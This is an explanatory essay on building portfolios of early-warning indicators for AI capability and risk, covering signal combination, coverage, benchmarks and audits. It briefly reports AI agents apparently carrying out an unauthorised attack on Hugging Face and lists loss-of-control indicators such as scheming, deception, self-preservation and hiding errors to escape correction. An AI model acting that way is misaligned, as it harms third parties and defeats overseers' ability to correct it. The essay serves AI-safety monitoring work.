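# Choosing a portfolio of AI indicators: coverage, redundancy and how to combine the signals

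## What an indicator portfolio is and why one indicator is not enough

Governments, AI developers and independent researchers track many measurements, hoping to learn early that AI systems are about to become much more capable, or more dangerous. An *indicator* is a quantity or event that people observe because it carries information about something they cannot yet observe directly. The *target event* is the development they want warning of. According to *Artificial Canaries*, a book chapter on early warning signs in AI, policymakers struggle to foresee a technology's effects before deployment, and after deployment it may be too late to shape them.

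A target event needs a definition precise enough that people could later agree whether it happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) offer two that are roughly this precise in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND. One is AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and the other is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. They argue that either one should make planners revise assumptions of slow progress.

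A *portfolio* is a set of indicators chosen and read together. Its *coverage* is the share of the capabilities, risks or routes to the target event that at least one indicator would register. *Redundancy* is overlap between indicators, so that one still gives the signal if another fails. Redundancy limits coverage when the portfolio's size is fixed, because in a portfolio of ten, each indicator that backs up another could have been used to track something new.

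An indicator *fires* when it passes a level that observers fixed in advance. One developer's safety framework, reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes plans for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". The threshold is set to flag that a model may reach a dangerous capability level before the next round of tests. The review gave the developer's risk monitoring half marks because it tracked only capabilities.

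### The kinds of AI indicator

Benchmark scores are the most familiar kind of indicator. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A current example comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026); METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. The assessment's central figure, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), is that Anthropic's score on an index built from many benchmarks has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But benchmarks stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's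 cyber evaluations in this way.

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker results on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

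Some indicators track what goes into AI, mainly computing power ("compute") and money. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of the largest training runs of early 2026 at $100 million to $1 billion, and rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals. Their rating covers how consistent and independent a signal is, and they caution that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability. For example, METR was confident that the speed-up at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, so someone who watched only compute would have missed it.

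Use and revenue indicators measure what people do with AI and what they pay for it. One example is spending on agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out work in many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, up 62% from September. Such spending is evidence that agents have some value to their users, but it also depends on price, habit and company policy.

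Incidents are harmful or unauthorised acts by AI systems, in testing or in real use. For example, OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own agents had likely carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies to AI a distinction that intelligence analysts make between an indicator, which is a behaviour that would signal trouble if it occurred, and an *indication*, which is documented evidence that it has occurred.

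Laboratories also publish figures on AI doing AI research. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports.

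Forecasts don't measure AI systems; forecasters read the other indicators and turn them into dates or probabilities. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. They rate the direction of such shifts as a robust signal and the dates themselves as a weak one.

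### What one firing is worth

An indicator can miss the target event or give a false alarm. Its *hit rate* is the probability that it fires when the event is coming, and its *false alarm rate* is the probability that it fires when the event is not coming. The hit rate divided by the false alarm rate is the *likelihood ratio* of a firing. More generally, a likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another.

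Suppose an observer gives a target event a 10% chance before looking at any evidence, and an indicator of that event has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 8. These numbers are invented, as they more or less have to be for events such as the automation of AI research. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can score forecasts of artificial general intelligence against an event that has not happened. For the same reason, nobody can measure an indicator's hit rate for such an event.

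In 1,000 situations of this sort, the event is coming in 100, and the indicator fires in 80 of those. It also fires in 90 of the 900 where the event is not coming. That makes 170 firings, of which 80 are correct, so a firing raises the probability of the event from 10% to 47%. The probability stays well below 80% because the situations where the event is not coming outnumber the others nine to one.

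The same sum is quicker in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 8 = 8/9, a probability of 8/17, or 47%.

An indicator that does not fire is also evidence. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, about 0.22, which lowers the probability to 2.4%. This holds only if someone took the reading, which may not have happened. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a notice that METR may measure a model some time after its release, or skip it.

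Suppose a second indicator with the same two rates fires too. If the two are independent, the observer multiplies the odds by 8 again, which gives 1/9 × 8 × 8 = 64/9, or a probability of 88%. Independent here means that, given the truth about the target event, one indicator firing doesn't change the chance that the other fires. The two will still tend to fire together over many situations, because both respond to the event.

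Suppose instead that the second indicator is a panel of forecasters who raise the alarm exactly when a certain benchmark fires. Judged alone, the panel has the same 80% and 10% as the benchmark, and a check of its record would find nothing wrong. But once the benchmark has fired, the panel is certain to fire whether or not the event is coming. The likelihood ratio that matters is the one *given what the observer already knows*, which here is 1/1, so the probability stays at 47%.

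| Reading | Event coming (100 situations) | Event not coming (900 situations) | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator fires | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| One indicator is silent | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Two independent indicators fire | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Only one of two independent indicators fires | 32 | 162 | 16% |
| Two independent indicators are silent | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |
| An indicator and its copy fire | 80 | 90 | 47% |

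### Why counting indicators misleads

Two alarms can therefore justify a probability of 88% or 47%, and an observer cannot tell which from the count alone. The error also grows with the size of the portfolio. Someone who treats ten copies of one indicator as ten independent signals will multiply the odds by 8 ten times and get about 119 million to one, when the odds should be slightly less than even.

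Anyone designing a portfolio has to work out what it is missing, which indicators duplicate each other, how useful each one is, and how to combine their signals.

A gap in coverage matters most when all the indicators are silent. Suppose the target event can arrive by two equally likely routes, and the indicator from the example covers only one. On the other, it fires only by accident, 10% of the time, so its overall hit rate drops to 45%. The probability of the event is now 33% after a firing, instead of 47%, and 6.4% after silence, instead of 2.4%. Adding more indicators on the covered route barely helps. However many there are, their combined silence never brings the probability below about 5%, because the event can still arrive by the other route. Real portfolios have such gaps. Chan and colleagues observe that benchmarks of AI research skill mostly test software engineering and neglect,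 for example, the choice of research ideas, and since progress is uneven, scores on the tested part are weak evidence about the rest.

Duplication is harder to see, because indicators with different names can register the same fact. The Institute for Security and Technology lists seven indicators of loss of control, including scheming, deception and self-preserving behaviour, and one mark of its second-highest warning level is the convergence of three or more indicators in a single case. By its definitions, a model that hides an error to escape correction could arguably register under all three. The case might well be serious, but the three indicators would reflect a single observation. Indicators that don't duplicate each other can also fail together when they share a cause of failure, such as leaked test data. Some duplication is still useful. METR skips some models, so a separate measure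 of long tasks is a sensible backup, provided nobody counts it as additional evidence when both measures give a warning.

Five independent indicators, each with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%, have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each. If all five fire, the combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or 7.6, a little less than the single indicator in the example gives alone. Real indicators can also differ widely. In the assessment of Anthropic, the benchmark index put the company's progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, while staff in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed doesn't measure the company's. Enthusiastic answers are likely whether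 or not research as a whole has sped up, so their likelihood ratio is near 1. METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

Someone then has to decide how to interpret the readings together. With the two independent indicators in the example, raising the alarm when either one fires catches 96% of target events, with a false alarm rate of 19%. Waiting for both to fire lowers the false alarm rate to 1%, but catches only 64% of events. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a missed event does compared with a needless alarm. Another option is a composite index, a single number computed from several indicators, but it loses information when the indicators disagree.

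The indicators disagree at present. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with OpenAI's records of its own research work. He argues that the length of real tasks agents can handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. OpenAI's records don't settle the matter because, as noted earlier, researchers choose what to delegate. But an average of the two series would describe neither the tests nor the work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the full title of METR's own November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

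## Choosing which capabilities to sample when progress is uneven

No portfolio can track every capability. The choice of which ones to sample matters because AI systems improve at different rates in different areas, so one test can't stand in for all the others. *Jagged progress* means that systems are strong on some hard tasks and weak on easier ones, and that a new version may gain a lot in one area and nothing in the area next to it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the phrase "jagged intelligence" and calls the pattern easy to observe and hard to explain.

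AI can do well on one task and poorly on another that looks similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. Small changes in wording or formatting can also change whether AI succeeds at a task. METR's November 2026 update showed the same unevenness on a larger scale, with strong results on easily checked tasks and weak results on tasks that require judgement.

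*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) quantifies how uneven AI progress is. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of cognitive skill. It divides that skill into ten domains worth ten points each and grades OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on them.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
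|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing accounted for 19 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained, while scores in three domains did not change. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead, since a system could score 90 and still be badly impaired by a zero on memory storage. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

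An average can also hide a strength, which is a problem for early warning. Suppose an index averages 20 domains, and one of them, such as the skills needed to engineer a pathogen, jumps from 20% to 80% in a quarter. The average rises by only 3 points. If each of the other 19 domains gains about 3 points less than usual, the index stays on trend.

Changing the formula that combines the scores may not help. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain and scores models with a range of aggregation exponents, which change how heavily weak domains count. This approach suits judging whether AI is general yet. For an observer worried about one dangerous capability, extra weight on the weakest domains makes the score less useful, because those domains hold it down while the dangerous capability improves.

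So the domains need separate readings, and the observer needs a list to choose them from.

### Where a list of domains can come from

A list of human abilities is the obvious starting point for choosing capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues take theirs from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. This protects the list against leaked questions and saturated benchmarks, though two graders may give the same model different total scores.

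*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the list leaves out six of the sixteen broad abilities in the model behind it. Touch, smell and movement, for example, have no domain of their own in the list, and Hendrycks and colleagues excluded physical skills on purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the list also omits autonomous agency, which matters more for warning. The definition also doesn't settle whether it is enough for a model to perform well when prompted.

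A deeper difficulty is that the human categories may not fit machines. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, argue that "reasoning" and "comprehension" are meaningful when applied to AI, but that "working memory" and "processing speed" reveal little. Those two make up a fifth of the AGI score. AI can also have one ability without another that accompanies it in people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, developers make up for missing long-term memory by feeding the model a whole codebase at once. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the resulting generality a brittle illusion that fails on work needing weeks of accumulated context. They may be right about generality, but a monitor mainly needs to know whether the system can do dangerous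 tasks. A person who could store no new memories could not run a long cyberattack, but an AI agent that keeps good notes perhaps could. A score of zero in a human category is therefore weak evidence that an AI cannot do a dangerous task.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also starts from human abilities but includes physical ones. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed nine scales, which 25 researchers reviewed in late 2024. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to AI reproducing every aspect of the human ability (level 5). The experts use good tests where they exist and rely on judgement elsewhere, as in social interaction and creativity.

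In the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, experts rated four capabilities at level 3: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. They rated social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (a system's monitoring of its own thinking), manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence at level 2. These ratings describe AI as of November 2024, before GPT-5, and the OECD planned a first update for early 2026.

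The OECD's nine capability ratings work well as a summary for policymakers, their intended readers, but they would give a late warning of danger. All nine currently sit at one of only two levels, and a rating rises only when a system shows most of the next level's abilities consistently and reliably. An AI that succeeded at a dangerous task one time in three would not change a rating, though it might already be a serious problem. Each rating also reflects the best AI in its field, so the set does not describe any single system. Creativity is rated 3 partly because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google, while the OECD's experts consider large language models typical level 2 systems. The scales can also place the same weakness at different levels. Overcoming hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts, comes at level 5 on the knowledge scale, while critical evaluation of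 knowledge comes at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD also chose which scales to include, and its first release left out a draft scale for consciousness that appears in the technical volume.

**Annotated task demands** reverse the procedure by starting with existing test questions and working out what each one requires. ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), developed by Zhou and colleagues, has 18 scales. Eleven concern cognitive abilities, five concern fields of knowledge, and the last two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. GPT-4o used written rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated between 0.75 and 0.94 with the agreed ratings of five people.

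A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. In a toy case from the paper, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales is given a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the task needs 4. In trials on 15 models, predictions of this kind ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong about 84% of the time, or 75% on benchmarks not used to train the predictor. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o.

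Demand ratings also show when a benchmark is mislabelled. The ADeLe Team checked 14 benchmarks and gave nine of them a validity of 0%, meaning that the abilities their designers claimed to test did not overlap with those the questions tested. A benchmark chosen to cover reasoning because of its name may therefore measure a different ability.

The method has the same gaps as the benchmarks it annotates. Most of the 20 don't test spatial reasoning or modelling other people's minds, and the ability estimates for modelling minds are based on only about 300 questions. Version 1.0 handles only text and has few tasks in which an agent must act and adapt. Persuasion and deception both depend on modelling minds, so they are among the capabilities the method measures least well.

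It is tempting to avoid the argument over categories by letting the data decide, through factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores. The ADeLe Team explains why this fails for warning. The method finds abilities by the differences between models, so an ability that every current model lacks produces no differences and never appears. The capability that nobody has yet is the one a warning system most needs on its list. (How much the remaining scores overlap is a separate statistical question.)

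**Occupations** give a third kind of list. Labour economists break jobs into tasks and ask which ones AI can do. Anthropic built its Economic Index by analysing millions of conversations with its Claude models and linking them to tasks in O*NET, an American database of occupations. The OECD objects that a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, each using several abilities at once, and that the index covers only work that people do through chat. The OECD's own measure of occupational exposure, from 2026, computes an AI Capability Gap index by comparing its nine ability ratings with what each occupation requires. A smaller gap means that current AI is closer to the job's requirements.

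Such a list fits target events that are themselves about work, such as the automation of half of AI research. It fits others poorly because job databases describe lawful employment, so they leave out capabilities such as designing pandemics or hiding one's intentions from an overseer.

Choosing capabilities by **risk pathway** means starting from a harm and working backwards to the capabilities it requires. Hendrycks and colleagues name several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, one that can run multi-stage cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and one that can acquire resources and defend its own existence. Their paper lists these types separately from the ten domains in its table, and the two lists serve different purposes.

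In *Artificial Canaries*, first published in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone work through a pathway to voter manipulation. They would begin by asking people who run online political campaigns, or government operations that use fake accounts, what still limits them. A plausible answer at the time was that targets stopped replying once they noticed they were talking to a bot. Specialists in language and machine learning would then list the advances that would remove this limit, and those advances would become the indicators. The OECD's level 3 rating for language suggests that this limit has since weakened a good deal, so a pathway's list of indicators needs revision as the limits behind it weaken. The list also covers only harms that someone has thought of, and the best-informed interviewees have reasons not to be frank.

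Experts can also repeat indicators that everyone already watches. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers what evidence would considerably change their minds. In the 22 transcripts that contain an answer, coding ability came up most often (eight times), frequently with a reference to METR's time horizons, a measure published about five months earlier. Interviews like these are useful for ranking known indicators, but they probably add little coverage.

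The ADeLe Team argues that the starting list matters less than people think, provided that researchers check which of its dimensions predict performance and drop the rest. This is a fair argument where test questions exist. Without them, there is no performance to predict, so an observer concerned about agents that evade control or assist with weapons has to take those domains from a pathway list. Ability lists are better for noticing changes that no pathway covers.

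### Drawing a sample from the list

Suppose a list has 20 domains, and capabilities relevant to the target event are developing in 3 of them, but nobody knows which. An observer who can afford five indicators picks five domains at random. The probability of missing all three is

17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 × 13/16 = 0.40,

so the sample includes at least one of the three with probability 60%.

| Domains drawn from 20 | At least one of the 3 | All 3 | Chance that a given one is in the sample |
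|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 1% | 25% |
| 8 | 81% | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | 11% | 50% |
| 15 | 99% | 40% | 75% |

The 60% figure is optimistic. It is right if a signal from any one of the three domains would be enough, for instance because all three always develop together. If the danger will come through one particular domain, the right figure is 25%, and even ten indicators only raise it to 50%. Uneven progress makes the second case more likely.

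One remedy is stratified sampling, which groups similar domains and places one indicator in each group. If 20 domains form five groups of four, a random draw of five domains leaves any given group empty 28% of the time, while a stratified draw never does. The gain depends on domains within a group progressing together, so that five indicators can cover all 20. If they progress independently, each domain still has only a one-in-four chance of being measured, as in a random draw. Domains that look similar may not progress together, since AI had opposite effects on similar-looking tasks in the consultants' experiment. Groups based on what tasks demand, as in ADeLe, are probably safer than groups based on subject matter, though Zhou and colleagues did not test them for this purpose.

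Another remedy is *extra weight on high-consequence domains*. Suppose the observer shortlists 8 domains that seem dangerous and takes all five indicators from that list. If the list contains all three domains that matter, each has a 62.5% chance of selection, against 25% for a random draw. If it contains two, the average chance across the three falls to 42%, and the missing domain cannot be selected. If it contains only one, the average is 21%, which is worse than a random draw. A randomly chosen shortlist of 8 would contain 1.2 of the three on average, so the method helps only if the observer can identify the domains that matter better than chance.

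Keeping one indicator outside the shortlist reduces coverage only slightly. If two of the three domains that matter are listed, putting four indicators on the list and one among the other 12 domains lowers the average chance of sampling each one from 42% to 36%, but raises the unlisted domain's chance from zero to about 8%. That gain is small, so the main reason to do this is that the shortlist may be badly wrong, in which case a portfolio confined to it would miss every domain that matters.

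If cheap indicators exist, a *broad cheap sweep* followed by deep tests does better than the random design. Suppose a rough indicator covers all 20 domains, with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20%. On average it flags 2.1 of the 3 domains where a dangerous capability is developing and 3.4 of the other 17, so 5.5 domains get deep tests. That is roughly as many as in the random design, but the chance of examining a given dangerous domain rises from 25% to 70%. This comparison leaves out the cost of the sweep.

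The sweep flags too many domains when everything is improving. If ordinary progress triggers the rough indicator in 60% of the harmless domains, about 12 domains will be flagged for deep tests, but the budget covers only five. Flagging only domains that improve faster than their own recent trend would fix this, but the sweep would have to run often and score the same things each time. The monthly expert survey that the OECD planned to launch in 2026, on capabilities that public benchmarks don't assess, could serve as such a sweep.

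#### Upstream milestones from a causal map

The designs above treat domains as separate. Cremer and Whittlestone instead look for capabilities that many others depend on, which they call canaries because they give early warning. In the example, if all three dangerous domains depended on a single milestone, one indicator could cover them all.

Cremer and Whittlestone's method has three steps. Researchers first interview experts from several fields to collect milestones on the way to a chosen event. If the event is human-level AI, Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine learning researchers what limits the methods they use, and treating each limit as a milestone. They advise against asking for the milestones directly, because human-level AI lies outside these researchers' daily experience. The experts then draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further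 progress on B, and they vote where they cannot agree. Finally, they identify the milestones with many outgoing arrows and the bottlenecks through which later milestones must pass.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that economic work requires. They used interviews in which 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience had named the main limits of current methods. The map produced three canaries:

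- forming abstract, separable representations, which they suppose underlies grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory
- flexible memory, which would unlock continual learning and the revision of old interpretations
- recognising things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention

The interviews were real, but the two of them drew the map alone and call it far from definitive. They say that only trials that track predictions against later progress could show how accurate the method is.

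GPT-5's profile allows a rough check of the map, on which mathematical reasoning and flexible memory both depend on abstract representations. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, which is closely related to flexible memory. This doesn't refute the map, since an arrow only means that progress becomes possible. But anyone who expected memory to follow soon after the gains in mathematics would have been wrong, at least until GPT-5. The map has no dates, and Cremer and Whittlestone leave time lags to future work. They also note that a canary may give little warning if later milestones follow it quickly.

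Some experimental evidence suggests that prerequisites may not arrive complete. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* describes a small network trained on a task with two known layers, where the second layer needs a quantity that the first computes. Learning the second layer gave the network a patchy version of the first, and this patchiness explained part of its failures. If larger systems learn in the same way, a downstream capability can appear while its upstream milestone still looks unfinished, and anyone waiting for the milestone would notice the capability late. The evidence comes from one artificial task, so it justifies keeping some indicators on the downstream domains but not discarding the map of prerequisites.

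Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a low bar for including a milestone because they would rather track some that turn out not to give early warning than miss one that does. They also recognise that a good map of which advances make others possible could help people who want to speed up AI research.

### Covering difficulty as well as subject

An indicator can sit in the right domain and still register nothing, because a benchmark responds only to models within a certain range of ability. A standard model from the statistics of examinations gives the probability that a system with ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d*:

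p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a system succeeds half the time when they are equal. For a benchmark whose questions all have the same difficulty, *p* is the expected score. Equal steps in ability then produce very unequal changes:

| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Gain from one more unit of ability |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 3 points |
| −2 | 12% | 15 points |
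| 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 1 point |

With 100 questions, luck typically shifts the difference between two models' scores by about 7 points in the middle of the range and by 1 or 2 points at the top. One unit of progress is clear at a score of 50% but can't be distinguished from luck at 98%.

Tests can't measure progress below their easiest level, just as they can't measure it above their hardest. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 on memory storage, which may mean either that memory did not improve in those two years or that it improved but stayed below the level where the tests begin.

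Spreading a test's questions over many difficulties lets it measure a wider range of ability, but makes it less precise near the middle of that range. Suppose one test has 100 questions at difficulty 0, and another has 20 questions at each of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. For a system of ability 0, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.20 units on the concentrated test and 0.32 on the spread test. For a system of ability 4, the errors are 0.75 and 0.36. The concentrated test suits an observer who knows roughly where the best models stand, and the spread test suits one who expects sudden jumps.

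Existing benchmarks tend to cluster in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that benchmarks measuring a given ability mostly contain questions around difficulty levels 3 and 4, where the models of the time differed from one another. They found too few very hard questions, and the best models still succeeded well above 0% of the time at level 5. Reasoning tests also vary widely in difficulty. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones. Two observers who each pick one such test could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, even though both would have nominally covered reasoning.

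Each important domain needs at least two tests: one that the best models pass about half the time, which shows the rate of progress, and a harder one that they mostly fail, which will become informative later. A test should be hard because it demands more of the ability it measures. Zhou and colleagues describe a common shortcut, amalgamation, in which test designers pack many easy problems into one question. A model that gets each simple sum right 95% of the time gets ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. The new test looks harder, but it requires the same arithmetic and only adds a penalty for occasional slips.

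Work on a replacement benchmark should start early. In the formula, going from a score of 50% to 95% takes 2.9 units of ability, and going from 80% to 95% takes 1.6. If models gain one unit every six months, a made-up but plausible rate, a benchmark at 80% has about nine months left before it reaches 95% and stops separating them. Designing a good successor can take longer than that, so work should begin when the best score is near 50%, even though the benchmark still seems to work well. Evaluators should then run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, so they can tell a jump in capability from an effect of changing tests.

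Fixed written levels make the changeover easier. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which scored 62% on a set of natural science questions and had an ability of 4.3 on such a scale. Repeating the hardest questions many times would push its average below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Similarly, questions at level 7 or 8 could be added without changing the estimates for older models much. The OECD planned to hold a workshop in 2026 and start developing new tests in 2027 for the levels of its own scales that lack adequate ones.

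## Gaps in the indicator sets that exist today

A coverage audit compares an existing set of indicators with a list of the domains that matter and shows which domains the set would miss.

### How to audit coverage

The audit is a table with capabilities, risks or routes to the target event as rows and indicators as columns.

1. Write the rows first, from one of the lists in the previous section. An auditor who starts from the indicators will tend to list only what they already measure, and no row will come out empty.
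2. Write the columns, noting who collects each indicator's data, how often, and for which AI systems.
3. For each cell, ask whether the indicator's reading would change if the capability rose to a worrying level next month. Mark the cell "direct" if the indicator tests that capability and "partial" if it tests only a related skill.
4. Look for rows with no mark, then for rows whose marks all come from one source. Two columns count as one source if both use the same data.

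Here is an invented portfolio of five indicators:

| | Coding benchmark | Long-task test | Time horizon | Developer's report on AI research tasks | Exam-style knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | direct | direct | direct | | |
| AI research | | partial | partial | direct | |
| Cyberattack | partial | | | | |
| Help with biological weapons | | | | | partial |
| Evading human oversight | | | | | |

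Only two of the five rows have a direct mark, so 40% is a safer estimate of the portfolio's coverage than the 80% from counting all four rows with any mark. Evaluators calculate the time horizon from the long-task results, so those two columns are a single source. The only direct mark for AI research comes from a developer's report on its own work. If the developer stopped publishing, direct coverage would drop to 20%.

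Overstating coverage also makes the absence of an alarm look too reassuring. This example uses the prior and alarm rates from the first section and five equally likely routes to the target event. If a portfolio is believed to cover four routes but actually covers two, the probability of the event after no alarm will be estimated at 4.0% when it should be 7.1%.

### An audit of public benchmarks

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) audited 194,955 benchmark questions against 22 concerns from European Union regulation. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice describes what their developers should do. The Code names 13 *capabilities*, or things a model can do, such as assisting a cyberattack, and 9 *propensities*, or ways a model tends to behave, such as inventing facts.

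To choose the columns, the researchers read public reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks the companies used. They kept five whose questions could be relevant to the Code's list, and dropped tests of coding accuracy and mathematics because they had little direct relevance to safety. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the reports mentioned, to see whether a newer test would do better.

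| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 | Hallucination |
| BBQ | Questions that probe for social stereotypes | 58,492 | Discriminatory bias |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 | Hallucination |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 tasks that models used to find difficult | 6,511 | Unreliable performance |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions by subject experts | 2,500 | Unreliable performance |
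| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite false answers | 790 | Hallucination |

Nearly 200,000 questions were too many to label by hand, so the researchers used an AI model. To choose one, they had human experts label a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark, and gave the same sample to three models. They chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels came closest to the experts'. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled the whole collection, and a question could receive several labels.

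Hallucination was the most common label, applied on average to 61.6% of a benchmark's questions, followed by unreliable performance at 31.2% and discriminatory bias at 17.2%. Few questions covered dangerous capabilities. Gemini labeled 31 questions as covering cyberattack, 17 as covering chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 as covering autonomy. It found none on evading human oversight, on self-replication or self-improvement, or on automated AI research. Collusion and conflict between AI systems, two of the nine propensities, also had no questions.

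Some of the larger counts are also weak evidence of coverage. The best-covered capability appeared to be handling images, sound and other media, with 9,502 questions, but most of these only describe something visual in text. BBQ supplies 96.4% of the questions on bias, so that row depends on one benchmark. Hallucination has the most questions of any row, but MMLU supplies more than four fifths of them, mostly because the method counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. MMLU also no longer separates the best models, so it can't register much further progress. Sarma and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in 2023 and that many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s.

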